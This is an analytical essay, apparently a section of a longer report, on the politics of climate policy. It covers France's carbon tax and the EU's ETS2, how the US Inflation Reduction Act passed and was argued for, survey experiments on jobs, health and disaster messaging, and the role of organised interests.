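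The equal payment might not have been the most popular use of the money even then. Respondents preferred to spend carbon revenue on the energy transition, including cleaner transport, and ranked the equal payment last of nine options. A cut in VAT came second, with 61% approval, although Washington's voters had placed no detectable value on a similar cut in 2016. At least 70% of respondents approved of stricter standards for new buildings and vehicles. The survey did not give the cost of these standards, so they may appeal partly because their costs are hard to see.

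### The tax since 2018 and the European carbon price

The carbon component is still €44.60 a tonne in 2026. The Ministère de l'Écologie reports that most energy duties have stayed at their 2018 levels, apart from temporary relief measures. The protesters therefore stopped the increases but did not remove the tax. The existing policy also survived in Washington in 2024.

Fuel has become much more expensive anyway. Diesel averaged €2.29 a litre in France in September 2026, a third more than in late February, according to 24matins' *Carburants, taxes, aides* (2026). The increase of about 57 cents is almost nine times what the cancelled tax rise of January 2019 would have added. The finance ministry refused to cut fuel taxes, citing the state of public finances.

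The European Union now plans to put a carbon price on these fuels too. In 2023 it adopted ETS2, a cap-and-trade system for road transport and buildings. Leduc (2026), in *SEQE 2*, estimates that it will add 10 to 15 cents a litre to fuel prices from 2028. The increase that France cancelled after the protests was 3 cents a litre on petrol and 6.5 cents on diesel.

The scheme includes protections that the French tax lacked. The EU also created a Social Climate Fund to help vulnerable households and small businesses, with up to €65 billion from permit sales under the original plan. Governments can use part of the money for direct payments, but most must go to investments such as insulation and cleaner transport. This is closer to what French respondents wanted than an equal payment would be. The scheme also has a reserve of permits to restrain prices. In October 2026 ministers doubled the number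 of permits it can release when the price passes €45 a tonne in 2020 prices, from 20 million to 40 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* (2026).

The yellow vests are an obvious precedent for this caution, although high energy prices would have worried governments anyway. The link is clearest in France. A new fuel charge stemming from EU rules was due there in January 2027, but the government has postponed it until 2028, after the next presidential election. RTL's *Une taxe sur le prix des carburants ?* (2026) reported that the government wanted to avoid new social unrest.

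The start of ETS2 has slipped by a year, from 2027 to 2028, and some governments want further changes. In July 2026 Romania, Italy, Poland and seven other countries asked the EU to revise the scheme (Dumitrescu, *Romania, nine other states call on EU to revise new CO2 pricing*, 2026). The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wrote to the European Commission in November to oppose any more changes, arguing that companies and households needed to be able to plan (Clean Energy Wire, *Merz urges EU to stick to 2028 start of carbon price*, 2026).

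## How did the Inflation Reduction Act pass, and how was it argued for?

Unlike the European Union, the US Congress left a carbon price on road fuel out of its main climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022. The act's supporters talked more about household bills than about the climate. But they had made much the same arguments to the senator whose vote they needed nearly nine months before he agreed, and he had rejected those arguments.

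### What the law paid for

Under the act as passed, the developer of a wind or solar farm could claim either a tax credit for each kilowatt-hour sold over ten years or a credit for a share of the construction cost. The act extended the second kind to batteries that store power for the grid. Suppose that a company spends $100 million on a battery that holds 400 megawatt-hours. At the rates in the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 (H.R. 5376)* (2022), it could claim the following:

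| What the company does | Credit rate | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Meets none of the conditions | 6% | $6 million |
| Pays prevailing wages and employs apprentices | 30% | $30 million |
| Also uses enough US-made steel, iron and equipment | 40% | $40 million |
| Also builds in a former coal area | 50% | $50 million |

Prevailing wages are the usual local rates for construction work. Meeting the wage and apprenticeship rules multiplies the basic credit by five. The coal bonus covers any census tract where a coal mine has closed since 2000 or a coal power station since 2010, and neighbouring tracts. If a US factory made the battery's cells and modules, the factory's owner could claim another $45 for each kilowatt-hour of capacity, or $18 million. In the best case, the federal government would give up $68 million in tax to get a $100 million battery built.

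These amounts depend on who builds the battery, where its parts come from and where it stands, not on how much carbon dioxide it saves. Construction unions, manufacturers and coal towns therefore had their own reasons to like the law, and politicians could truthfully tell them so.

The electric car credit had similar conditions. Half of the $7,500 depended on where the battery's minerals came from, and half on where companies made its parts. The required share of North American parts would rise from 50% in 2023 to 100% in 2029. Couples with incomes above $300,000 could not claim the credit, and most cars priced above $55,000 did not qualify.

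Ron Wyden, the Oregon senator who steered the tax credits through the Senate, told Inside Climate News that he had made them as broad as possible to build a coalition. They covered carbon capture, nuclear power and hydrogen as well as wind and solar, and rural electricity cooperatives could claim them too.

The act also included some taxes and charges. Official estimates suggested that new taxes on large corporations would more than cover the cost of the energy credits. Oil and gas companies had to pay for excess leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. This charge is a narrow form of carbon price, and the Carbon Tax Center, which campaigns for carbon taxes, saw it as a potentially important precedent. Congress also revived a tax on crude oil to pay for cleaning up hazardous waste. The tax is 16.4 cents a barrel, or about 0.4 cents a gallon, compared with 22 cents a gallon for a carbon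 tax of $25 a tonne.

### Fifty votes and a budget rule

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, because it takes 60 to end a debate. Democrats controlled only 50 in 2022, plus the tie-breaking vote of Vice President Kamala Harris. They therefore passed the Inflation Reduction Act through budget reconciliation, which limits debate to 20 hours so a simple majority can pass a bill. Congress had enacted 23 laws this way by early 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2025).

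Reconciliation is for adjusting taxes, spending and debt, and the Senate's Byrd rule is meant to keep everything else out. Any senator can object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or that changes them only incidentally to some other purpose. Setting the rule aside takes 60 votes. A tax credit for wind farms easily satisfies the rule, but a requirement that power companies use more clean electricity would probably violate it, because the requirement itself has no direct effect on the federal budget.

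This explains why the act contains so many credits and so little regulation, but not why it lacks a carbon tax, which would have qualified because it raises revenue. *Could a Carbon Tax Save the Build Back Better Agenda?*, published in 2021 by the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that such a tax could continue beyond the ten-year budget period because it would not add to the deficit.

### What Democrats dropped

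The act grew out of Build Back Better, a $3.5 trillion plan that combined climate measures with childcare, preschool and other social programmes. The plan's central climate measure was a $150 billion clean electricity programme. Its supporters had turned a clean energy standard into a payment scheme that could pass without Republican votes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Democrats’ Clean Energy Plan Faces Skeptics On, Off the Hill*. The programme would have given grants to power suppliers that increased their clean generation by at least 4% a year and fined those that didn't.

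Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a Democrat who chaired the energy committee, opposed the programme. He was one of the largest recipients of fossil fuel campaign money in Congress. He also had an argument, which was that the government shouldn't pay companies for what they were already doing. (The same complaint applies to the tax credits that he later voted for.)

Manchin raised this objection in a private call with the energy secretary and six power companies, according to *Here's what Manchin told the Biden team on climate* (Storrow, Waldman and Clark, 2021). Only one of the six had publicly backed the programme. American Electric Power, which ran three coal plants in West Virginia, had raised concerns about it but said that the tax credits would do the most to help it build renewables. Later that month the White House published a new outline that left out both the programme and the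 methane fee (The Hill, *Biden's proposed reconciliation framework drops clean electricity program, methane fee*). The final act restored the fee but not the programme, which one think tank had expected to deliver about a third of the whole plan's emission cuts.

Wyden was meanwhile working on a carbon fee. According to the Tax Policy Center's *Rethinking Climate Policy and IRS FAQs*, it might have started at $15 to $18 a ton, much like the fee Washington State's voters had rejected. President Biden had promised not to raise taxes on anyone earning less than $400,000 a year. Sobczyk, Koss and Dumain (2021) reported in *Carbon tax fight brews among Democrats* that senators were discussing ways to reconcile the fee with this promise, such as exempting gasoline and refunding most of the money.

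Manchin said the carbon tax was "not on the board at all right now", but it would have been in trouble even with his support, because other Democrats were also against it. Senator Jon Tester of Montana said, "It's just not going to work." Representative Sean Casten of Illinois doubted that any carbon price could win over even a majority of House Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner's *Daily on Energy*. Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, who strongly favoured carbon pricing, told Sobczyk and colleagues that he did not want it in this bill.

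### Two attempts to persuade Manchin

By November 2021 the White House was already arguing for the plan on Manchin's terms. He had asked for one that fought inflation, was fiscally responsible and created jobs. The White House answered that the plan would reduce the deficit and lower the cost of healthcare, childcare and housing, and that 17 Nobel Prize-winning economists had said it would reduce inflation (Psaki (2021), *Statement by Press Secretary Jen Psaki on Build Back Better*). The House passed its version later that month. In December Manchin rejected the plan anyway, citing inflation as a reason. The White House replied that, if he meant to end the talks, this was a "sudden and inexplicable reversal" (Psaki (2021), *Statement from Press Secretary Jen Psaki*).

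Talks resumed in 2022, and on 14 July Manchin halted them again. "My main concern was inflation," he said later, according to KTVZ's *Basement talk, virtual handshake led to Manchin-Schumer deal*. Business and union leaders, including Bill Gates, lobbied him to change his mind (Prater (2022), *Bill Gates was among a ‘wide range’ of CEOs and labor bosses*). On 27 July Manchin and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, announced a deal.

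The bill, much changed by then, would spend $369 billion on energy and climate and $64 billion on health insurance subsidies, and leave more than $300 billion to reduce deficits (Fortune, 2022). The new spending was far below the $1.5 trillion limit Manchin had wanted in 2021 (Bloomberg, *Manchin’s Opposition May Doom Clean-Power Plan Biden Backs*, 2021).

Manchin also won a promise from Biden, Schumer and Speaker Nancy Pelosi to make it easier to get permits for energy projects, including pipelines. The act itself supported more offshore energy production, from both fossil fuels and wind (Beveridge & Diamond's *Inflation Reduction Act Signed Into Law*). Aronoff (2022), in *Towards a unified theory of Biden’s climate deal*, doubts that helping oil and gas was much of a sacrifice for other Democrats, because she sees little sign that they resisted it.

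Senator Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona held out for another week. The Senate then passed the bill on 7 August with no Republican votes, after Harris broke the 50–50 tie, according to Steptoe's *Senate Passes the Inflation Reduction Act*.

Good Authority's *How did the Democrats’ major spending bill get off life support?* counts the new name among the changes that Democratic leaders made to secure votes. Gasoline had recently passed $5 a gallon, and inflation was a serious problem for Democrats before the November elections. The Bulwark, a political magazine, called the name "preposterous", because none of the bill's main provisions was designed to reduce inflation. It argued that Manchin wanted to look as though he was killing his party's agenda while he saved part of it. His announcement, which declared that "Build Back Better is dead", supports that reading.

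Republicans dismissed the bill's new name. Mitch McConnell, their leader in the Senate, complained of "a false new label slapped on the front". Senator John Cornyn of Texas said that Democrats could change the name as many times as they wanted (Office of Senator John Cornyn, *Cornyn Blasts Manchin’s New Build Back Broke Bill*, 2022).

The name may have made it easier for Manchin to defend his vote in a conservative state. The inflation argument is less likely to have persuaded him, since he had heard it in 2021 and said no. The changes to the bill probably mattered more. It was now far smaller and set aside hundreds of billions of dollars to reduce the deficit. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 had also made energy security more urgent, which suited Manchin because he wanted more American energy of every kind.

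### What supporters told each audience

Manchin's statement, *Manchin Supports Inflation Reduction Act Of 2022* (Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, 2022), begins with inflation and the national debt. He then turned to energy and assured readers that the bill "does not arbitrarily shut off our abundant fossil fuels". The "clear and present danger" he warned of was dependence on hostile countries for energy and supply chains.

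Biden addressed a national audience the next day in *Remarks by President Biden on the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022*. He put cheaper prescription drugs first, health insurance second, and energy and climate third. He mentioned the climate crisis and went straight on to savings on family energy bills. He quoted Al Gore for people worried about climate change and Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary, for people worried about prices.

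Biden made his arguments in a similar order when he signed the act on 16 August (*Remarks by President Biden at Signing of H.R. 5376*, 2022). He called the act "the biggest step forward on climate ever" and accused every Republican in Congress of voting against tackling the climate crisis, lowering energy costs and creating good jobs. He did not describe floods, fires or any other consequence of warming in either speech.

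Competition with China was less prominent in these speeches than later accounts of the act might suggest. Biden raised it in July while discussing a separate bill to subsidise computer chips, but he didn't mention China when he signed the Inflation Reduction Act. Manchin did complain about relying on China for critical minerals. Aronoff reports that Brian Deese, who led Biden's National Economic Council, saw competition with China as central to the administration's industrial policy.

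Biden started with the health measures, which were popular, and the Carbon Tax Center thinks they were partly meant to help win support for the climate provisions. Energy and climate accounted for 85% of the $433 billion that the July deal would spend on climate and health insurance, but someone listening to him could easily have missed that this was mainly a climate law.

Supporters did argue from climate danger, often when speaking to people who already shared their concern. Evergreen Action, a climate campaign group, wrote in a memo that the law would give the country "a fighting chance" of meeting Biden's commitments to cut emissions, but it put this after lower energy costs and good jobs (*The Climate Impact of the Inflation Reduction Act*, 2022). In December 2022 Biden tweeted that he had run for office partly to confront "the existential threat climate change poses" (Vote Smart, *One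 of the reasons I ran for office*, 2022). He used similar words in a speech on the act's first anniversary, but put the existential threat at the end of a list that began with lower costs for families (The American Presidency Project).

### Who needed persuading?

The economic case won over no Republicans in Congress. Wyden told Inside Climate News that Republican senators couldn't name a problem with a credit that treated all clean technologies alike. In his view, they would not defy McConnell, who wanted the party to oppose any Democratic climate plan.

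The argument may not have reached many voters either. The public had no vote on the act, and a year later some commentators were citing polls as evidence that voters had yet to notice the act, according to Carbon Tax Center. This evidence is second-hand, but it fits with Washington State's two failed campaigns.

The bill's supporters had to persuade Democratic lawmakers. Any one of the 50 senators could have blocked the bill, so those who cared most about climate change had power over it, as Manchin did. In October 2021 Senator Tina Smith of Minnesota, who had championed the clean electricity programme, said that she could not support a bill that failed to cut emissions enough. *Democrats’ landmark climate proposal teeters* (Dillon, Sobczyk and Dumain, 2021) reported that environmental groups were making similar demands.

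The way the plan shrank suggests that this pressure worked. Climate measures made up nearly $700 billion of the original $3.5 trillion, or about a fifth, according to CSIS. By July 2022 Democrats had cut them roughly in half but had given up most of the other new spending. If Democrats had cared only about household bills, they would have had little reason to keep clean-energy credits and give up childcare. Manchin's preferences also mattered, since he had said he would not vote for "a reckless expansion of government programs".

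Activists had helped to make climate change a priority for Democrats. Grist, an environmental news site, gives much of the credit to the Sunrise Movement, a youth group launched in 2017. The group strongly influenced the Green New Deal, a proposal for public investment and jobs that left out a carbon tax. Senator Ed Markey, who co-wrote the failed 2009 cap-and-trade bill, said that "countless young people" had revived the fight for climate action. Alarm about the climate therefore helped to put the law on the agenda, even though its sponsors seldom led with it in public.

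### A new strategy or one senator's veto?

Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes, political scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, argued for this kind of law in 2020. They wrote that "carbon pricing has the politics backward", because a tax gives opponents an easy target. They wanted governments to start by weakening polluters' political power and building coalitions of people with something to fight for. After the act passed the Senate, Mildenberger told Inside Climate News it was "serious, transformative industrial policy".

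Their ideas did reach the people who wrote the law. Stokes advised Evergreen Action, a group founded by former aides to Governor Jay Inslee of Washington, and worked closely with congressional staff. Wyden said academics had made "a very significant contribution". They had told him that earlier proposals failed mainly because even the Democrats had not formed a coalition behind them.

Good Authority, a political science website, gives more credit to party leaders, who were willing to give up or change much of the original plan to secure their members' votes. The removal of the clean electricity programme supports this view. Stokes had helped develop the programme, and it fitted her strategy of investing directly in clean power, but one senator's opposition was enough to remove it.

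The Carbon Tax Center disputes the claim that carbon pricing held back a law like the Inflation Reduction Act for decades. It argues that Republican gains in Congress blocked climate laws after 2010, and that clean energy had only recently become cheap enough to subsidise on this scale. James Stock, a Harvard economist, told Grist that in the mid-2000s there were few good ways to cut emissions other than using less energy.

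The new strategy probably explains why Democrats had a large package of tax credits ready and why so few of them fought for a carbon fee. It doesn't explain why the package lost its clean electricity programme, or why Manchin accepted in July 2022 what he had refused the previous December. Those outcomes depended on the Senate's narrow margin and on what Manchin wanted. Mildenberger himself called the act "probably the only political pathway that was available in this very tenuous Congress". With a few more Democratic senators, the clean electricity programme might have survived, but the carbon fee probably would still have failed because it also lacked support in the House.

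## Does talking about jobs or health win more support for climate policy than talking about disaster?

Supporters of the Inflation Reduction Act talked more about household bills and jobs than about climate disaster. Survey experiments can test whether such arguments increase support by describing the same policy to different groups and changing only the reason given for it.

In most of these experiments, the reason given for climate policy made little difference to support for it. Health messages did somewhat better than others in some studies, while messages about the economy usually did no better than messages about climate risk. Warnings of disaster made people more willing to share information about climate change, but put off some people who were less convinced about it. In the largest trials, even the best messages raised support for climate policy by only a few points out of 100.

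### Benefits compared with climate risk

The case for talking about co-benefits rests partly on *Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world* (Bain, Milfont and colleagues, 2015), which surveyed 6,196 people from 24 countries, most of them university students. The researchers asked participants to imagine their country in the future if it had acted on climate change, and whether it would have a stronger economy, less disease or kinder people. They then compared the answers with people's willingness to act, for example by voting for green politicians or saving energy. They also entered participants in a draw for $150 and asked how much of the prize they would give to an environmental organisation.

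People who expected economic and scientific progress, or a more caring society, were more willing to act. Among those who accepted that climate change was real, these expectations were linked to willingness to act about as strongly as the belief that climate change was important. The pattern was similar among the 908 people who doubted that it was real. Expecting less pollution and disease, which campaigners often promise, had the weakest link overall.

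But Bain and colleagues did not test any messages. People who already like climate policy will probably expect it to do good, so their support may cause those expectations rather than result from them. The researchers acknowledged that they needed other evidence to establish cause.

In two experiments described in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, Bernauer and McGrath (2016) randomly assigned a total of 1,664 Americans to read different justifications for climate policy. One was that it would reduce the risks of climate change. The others were that it would bring economic benefits, stronger communities or better health. Parts of the experiments closely followed an earlier study in which Bain's team had reported that such messages could move people who denied climate change.

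None of the alternatives did significantly better than climate risk on support for government policy, people's intentions to cut their own emissions, or their willingness to take part in environmental politics. Among people who did not think climate change was serious, some of the estimated effects on policy support were negative and fairly large, but they could have been due to chance.

Bernauer and McGrath concluded that policymakers should keep climate risk as the main justification, because attention and money are limited and the gains from switching are unproven. Their result supports that advice only weakly. If all the reasons work equally well, a campaigner loses nothing by choosing the one that suits a particular audience or ally. With 1,664 people divided between several texts, the experiments could also easily have missed a gain of two or three points.

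A larger study found more of a difference. Anthropocene Magazine's *Researchers discover how to frame climate communications* (2022) reports that health messages raised support for climate policy in every country but Germany, out of five studied. Environmental messages raised it in all five. Economic messages had no effect in any country, and messages about migration reduced support.

*Communicating the health implications of global environmental change*, a systematic review, describes what appears to be the same study. In that study, 7,500 participants saw pairs of messages and chose the one that made them more supportive. This design measures which message people think persuades them, and they can be wrong, as a later trial on Facebook suggests.

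The review also covers five studies that compared a health message with an unrelated text or no text. In four of them, people who read the health message showed more support for climate policy. That is encouraging for doctors who want to speak up about the climate, but it doesn't help a campaigner choose between health and disaster, because these studies didn't compare the health message with another message about the climate.

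Campaigners may also be able to combine these arguments rather than choose between them. Another review, *Public Engagement with Climate Change and Health*, describes a US study that gave people information about health risks, solutions and what they could do. Of the three, information about solutions worked best on its own, but all three together worked substantially better than any one or two. But Bain and colleagues mention research in which arguments about climate danger and co-benefits seemed to cancel each other out among American conservatives.

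### What warnings of disaster do

*Apocalypse Soon?* (Feinberg and Willer, 2011) was an early argument against using alarming messages. In small experiments, people who strongly believed that the world is fair became more sceptical about global warming after reading a dire message. Feinberg and Willer explained that a disaster striking innocent people contradicts that belief, and that some readers resolve the conflict by doubting the disaster.

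The best evidence comes from a much larger trial by Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. They tested 11 short exercises and messages, chosen from proposals by behavioural scientists, on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. A control group read a literary passage instead.

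The researchers measured four outcomes: belief in climate change, support for nine policies (including higher carbon taxes), willingness to share a climate fact on social media, and effort on a tedious task. The task was to search for particular combinations of digits, and the researchers donated one tree for each page a person completed, up to eight.

The gloomy message increased willingness to share the most, raising the proportion of people willing to do so by about 12 percentage points. Writing a letter to a child about what one was doing for the climate raised policy support the most, but only by 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. The gloomy message reduced policy support among people with low to moderate belief in climate change. These people were a minority, since average belief was about 86 out of 100, and none of the exercises reduced support across the whole sample.

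The gloomy message also reduced tree planting, and tiredness seems likely to explain at least part of this. The exercises that reduced planting were the ones that took longest, so people may just have wanted to finish the survey. The letter to a child appeared to reduce planting too, although it was hardly a message of despair. The researchers also consider it possible that the gloomy message made people feel that planting a few trees was pointless.

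The trial by Vlasceanu and colleagues provides a good deal of evidence about the effects of alarm. But they did not test a message about jobs or health, so the trial can't show whether either would have done better.

Stronger language may add little even when it does no harm. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* compared two messages among 10,527 people. One described scientists' agreement that humans are changing the climate, and the other added that scientists agree it is a crisis. Both messages made people's estimates of the scientific consensus considerably more accurate, but they only slightly affected worry and had no direct effect on support for public action. Adding the word "crisis" made no difference to these results.

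*A Psychological and Linguistic Analysis* tested different ways of presenting a 2024 scientific report on the climate, subtitled "Perilous Times on Planet Earth". Its two studies found that attitudes and intentions were hard to change however the report was presented. A journalistic version that emphasised what people could do had modest effects, but only among Democrats.

### Two large American trials from 2026

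Small studies are more likely to get published if they find surprising results than if they find nothing, so the older literature may make messages look more powerful than they are. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) guarded against this by using a registered report, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results.

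The researchers first repeated earlier experiments on three much-cited strategies, using 3,216 people, and found limited evidence that they worked. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of them changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental organisations.

The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans. This counts against a common reason for using co-benefits, that conservatives need a different argument from everyone else. Climate Advocacy Lab, which advises campaigners, reviewed 76 persuasion tests and drew the same conclusion, having found people across the political spectrum equally persuadable.

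The message that did most to convince people that the world had warmed described the scientific consensus, not jobs or disaster, according to *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026). Even that message changed beliefs by only a few points. Voelkel compared such messages to a session of physical therapy, which can show what needs to change but doesn't fix the problem for good. Robb Willer, who helped lead the project and had studied dire messages with Feinberg in 2011, told Reinhart and Pobis that he was open to finding that psychological techniques don't help, in which case researchers should put their energy elsewhere.

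Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, looked for ways to turn people into advocates. They tried 17 messages on 31,324 Americans, and then gave them chances to sign a petition, write to a politician, donate money and so on. Three of the messages are close to the arguments in this debate:

- A text on co-benefits promised jobs, economic growth, cleaner air and energy security, and asked people to write about benefits they had experienced themselves.
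- A text on health called climate change the biggest global health threat of the century.
- A text on disaster warned of rising seas, stronger hurricanes and droughts that would hurt vulnerable people most, and paired this with possible solutions.

None of the three messages had the largest effect on any of the main outcomes. The most consistently effective message told people that campaigns like theirs had succeeded before and that taking part would make them happier. One of its examples was the Sunrise Movement's role in the Inflation Reduction Act. The message raised a combined measure of public advocacy, such as joining a mailing list or promising to attend a march, by 10 percentage points, and political advocacy by 6.

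A message about keeping America's natural wonders pure and sacred did about as well, and had positive effects among Republicans too. People who learned how climate change was raising their own household costs became 6 points more likely to promise to fly less or eat less beef. That message was about harm, but harm that was already happening to the reader's budget.

These effects are larger than those on policy support in the other trials, perhaps partly because many people already favour climate policy but do little about it. Average support across the 63 countries was 72 out of 100, which leaves much less room to persuade people than to get supporters to act.

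### Why a jobs programme is different from a sentence about jobs

A campaigner can change the reason given for a policy or ask lawmakers to change the policy itself. People often call both "making it about jobs", but they have different effects.

One of the videos in Goldwert and colleagues' trial mentioned that 1.5 million Americans could find jobs in green sectors. Suppose supporters of a proposed state carbon tax of $25 a tonne put this figure in a leaflet, and a worker at a coal power station reads it. The tax would still raise her gasoline bill by about $115 a year, and she might still lose her job. Opponents of the tax can truthfully tell her that the leaflet doesn't entitle her to any of the 1.5 million jobs.

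Now suppose the bill sets aside a third of the revenue to pay people to insulate homes, and workers from closing power stations get the first offer of these jobs. The worker can check this in the bill, and unions and building contractors have a reason to lobby for it. Unlike the leaflet, the programme uses money that the state could otherwise have used to cut the sales tax. Supporters can print the same sentence about jobs with or without the programme, but the programme would help make it true.

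Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020) ran a conjoint experiment in *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support*. Americans choosing between climate packages preferred those that included affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee.

Some respondents may have wanted a higher minimum wage whether or not it came with a climate policy. That wouldn't bother a politician trying to assemble a majority, but it means the result is evidence for offering people additional benefits alongside climate policy rather than for changing how campaigners talk about carbon.

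In *Renewable energy policy design and framing influence public support in the United States*, Stokes and Warshaw (2017) gave people different information about a proposed state rule that would make power companies use more renewable energy. Support depended on what people were told about the rule's effects on household electricity bills, jobs and pollution, and about whether politicians from both parties backed it.

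This experiment falls between reframing and redesign. Lawmakers can change the cost to households by changing the rule, but the number of jobs is a forecast that campaigners can mention or leave out and their opponents can dispute. A jobs forecast that raises support in a survey will help in a real campaign only as long as people believe it.

The survey evidence on redesign has its own weakness, because respondents have to trust that the programme would deliver the benefits described. Voters in Washington State and survey respondents in France gave little weight to benefits they had only been promised.

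I still expect redesigning policies to matter more than reframing them. Engstrom (2026), in a discussion paper for Sweden's Beijer Institute, notes that most citizens are reluctant to accept costly policies, especially new taxes. Redesigning a policy can reduce its cost, unlike giving people a better reason to support it. Bain and colleagues, who did more than most to promote co-benefits as a message, also argued that governments had to build the benefits into the policies.

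### What people do when nobody is running a survey

Surveys make it easy to sound committed. In Goldwert and colleagues' trial, the people in the control group had seen no message about the climate, but many of them still promised a great deal:

| What people in the control group did | Share |
|---|---|
| Committed to supporting climate-friendly politicians | 68% |
| Committed to attending a climate march | 65% |
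| Donated to an environmental organisation | 49% |
| Wrote a letter to their political representative | 41% |
| Signed up for a climate group's newsletter | 22% |
| Reported signing a petition | 19% |
| Shared a video online | 16% |

It is hard to believe that two thirds of Americans would turn up at a climate march. The lower rows are probably a better guide to how many people will act when it takes a little effort, although even the people counted there were in a paid study and had the form in front of them.

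In *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) tested messages on people who hadn't agreed to take part in a survey. They worked with Extinction Rebellion, a British protest movement that was holding public talks in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. In the week before each talk, more than 350,000 Facebook users living nearby saw adverts for it. Each user saw one randomly chosen version.

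Some adverts made a polite request, and others told people what to do, with phrases such as "don't stand by idly". The pictures showed flooding, a protest or a diverse group of people. Commands got more clicks than requests, and pictures of flooding got more than the other pictures. Adverts that combined a command with a picture of flooding got the most.

Before the trial, the researchers held focus groups, and most participants said they would prefer a polite request. Different people later saw the adverts, so the trial doesn't show that anyone acted against their own stated preference, but it does suggest that asking people which message they like is a poor way to choose one. That is a reason to be careful with the five-country study, in which people picked the message they thought had made them more supportive.

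In *Tell, don't ask*, an interview about the trial, Shreedhar (2026) suggests that a polite tone makes an emergency sound less credible, since "why don't you think about doing something?" is an odd thing to say during a flood. The explanation is plausible, but the trial couldn't test it because it measured only clicks.

The click rates were also low. In *Currently reading Shreedhar et al. (2026) on “Tell don’t ask”*, Glessmer (2026) reports that about 2% of people clicked on the most successful advert in the most successful city, and about 1.5% in the other two. Nobody knows how many people went to the talks, and Glessmer points out that some may have clicked out of curiosity or to confirm their prejudices.

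Birmingham had the most clicks and Cardiff the fewest, even though Cardiff faces a higher risk of flooding. Shreedhar thinks a picture of a flood works only if people know about the local risk and connect it with climate change.

In LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026), Shreedhar goes further than the evidence in concluding that "Asking nicely backfires". Polite adverts got fewer clicks than commanding ones, but they may still have brought in people who would otherwise never have heard of the talk. The trial shows that urgency and pictures of damage can attract attention to a protest group's event. It had no adverts about jobs or health, so we don't know whether an advert about cheaper heating, for example, would have attracted more.

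### Why support, sharing and action can move in opposite directions

A gloomy message could make people share more but plant fewer trees and, in some cases, support climate policy less, because these are different tasks and the message affected different people.

A warning can make the problem seem more worth mentioning without making a particular solution seem more attractive or a dull task more interesting. Sharing takes a second, and people tend to pass on alarming news. Supporting a carbon tax means accepting a cost, and planting trees in the experiment took time and concentration, which people had already used to read the message.

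In the 63-country trial, people who supported more climate policy also planted more trees, as did people who were willing to share. But the gloomy message affected people differently depending on whether they already believed in climate change, which the averages don't show. Doubters became less supportive of policy, although even some of them became more willing to share.

This matters because a campaign sometimes needs recruits and sometimes needs votes. If a group shows an advert to 350,000 people and 2% of them click, it has reached 7,000 people who may be interested. For recruitment, it hardly matters if the advert irritated many of the other 343,000. It matters more in a campaign for a ballot measure, because those people can vote.

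Among supporters of the Inflation Reduction Act, activists warned of disaster while sponsors talked about household costs. The experiments suggest that this division of work was sensible, but they don't prove that it helped pass the act.

### What happens when opponents answer back

The big trials typically show people one message and ask for their views a few minutes later. In a real campaign, people also hear from opponents of the policy, who usually talk about its cost.

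Bernauer and McGrath think they found so little effect from framing partly because Americans had already been hearing arguments for and against climate policy for years, so one more paragraph about green jobs was unlikely to be news to them. People also tend to choose information that agrees with what they already believe, so those whom a campaign most needs to persuade may be the least likely to see its message. Framing should work best on people who know little about the subject and don't hold strong views.

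Mentioning a climate policy's costs can reduce support much more than a good message raises it. In Douenne and Fabre's French survey, approval of a carbon tax and dividend was 27 points lower when the question spelled out the costs. The two questions differed in other ways, but the gap is far larger than any effect in the message trials, and an opposing campaign can draw attention to the costs every day. Washington's campaigns seem to have sharply reduced support for a carbon tax there.

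A jobs message may be easier to attack than it looks in a survey. Opponents can reply that the new jobs will be somewhere else, or that higher energy prices will destroy existing ones, and voters have no simple way to check who is right. Against a message about health or disaster, opponents can reply that one state's tax will barely affect the outcome. Bernauer and McGrath called for experiments that test arguments alongside opposing replies, because the message that wins the most support on its own may not keep the most support once opponents respond.

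Experiments that show people a message only once can also underestimate its effect. Climate Advocacy Lab notes that all 76 tests in its review used one-off messages, often in plain text, and that repetition or a long conversation can have more effect. A well-funded campaign might therefore do better than the trials suggest, if its opponents can't afford to repeat their own message as often.

A gain of a few points could decide a close vote, but most of the carbon price votes in this history weren't close. Washington's 2018 measure fell 6.6 points short of a majority, so it would have lost even if a message had added 4 points and the whole gain had lasted until election day.

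## Did organised interests matter more than the message?

A message can persuade voters without persuading the people who decide what goes into a law. Several political scientists think that climate laws succeed or fail mainly according to which companies, unions and campaign groups expect to gain or lose from them. The cap-and-trade bill that the US House passed in 2009 is a good test of this view, because its supporters promised jobs and it still did not pass the Senate. Switzerland is another, because its people have recently voted on fuel levies, a modest subsidy programme and a very large one.

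### Why the losers organise first

Imagine a state with 3 million households and one oil refinery. A carbon tax would cost the refinery's owner $60 million a year. It would give each household cleaner air and a slightly safer climate worth $20 a year, or $60 million in total. The owner could sensibly spend several million dollars to stop the tax, much as oil refiners did in Washington State in 2018. A household that campaigned for the tax would gain $20 at most, and would get the same $20 if other people did the campaigning. So the owner will hire lobbyists and the households won't, even though both sides have the same amount at stake.

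Now suppose the state pays a battery manufacturer $60 million a year and raises the money by taxing each household $20. The manufacturer has a good reason to hire lobbyists, and few taxpayers will notice the cost.

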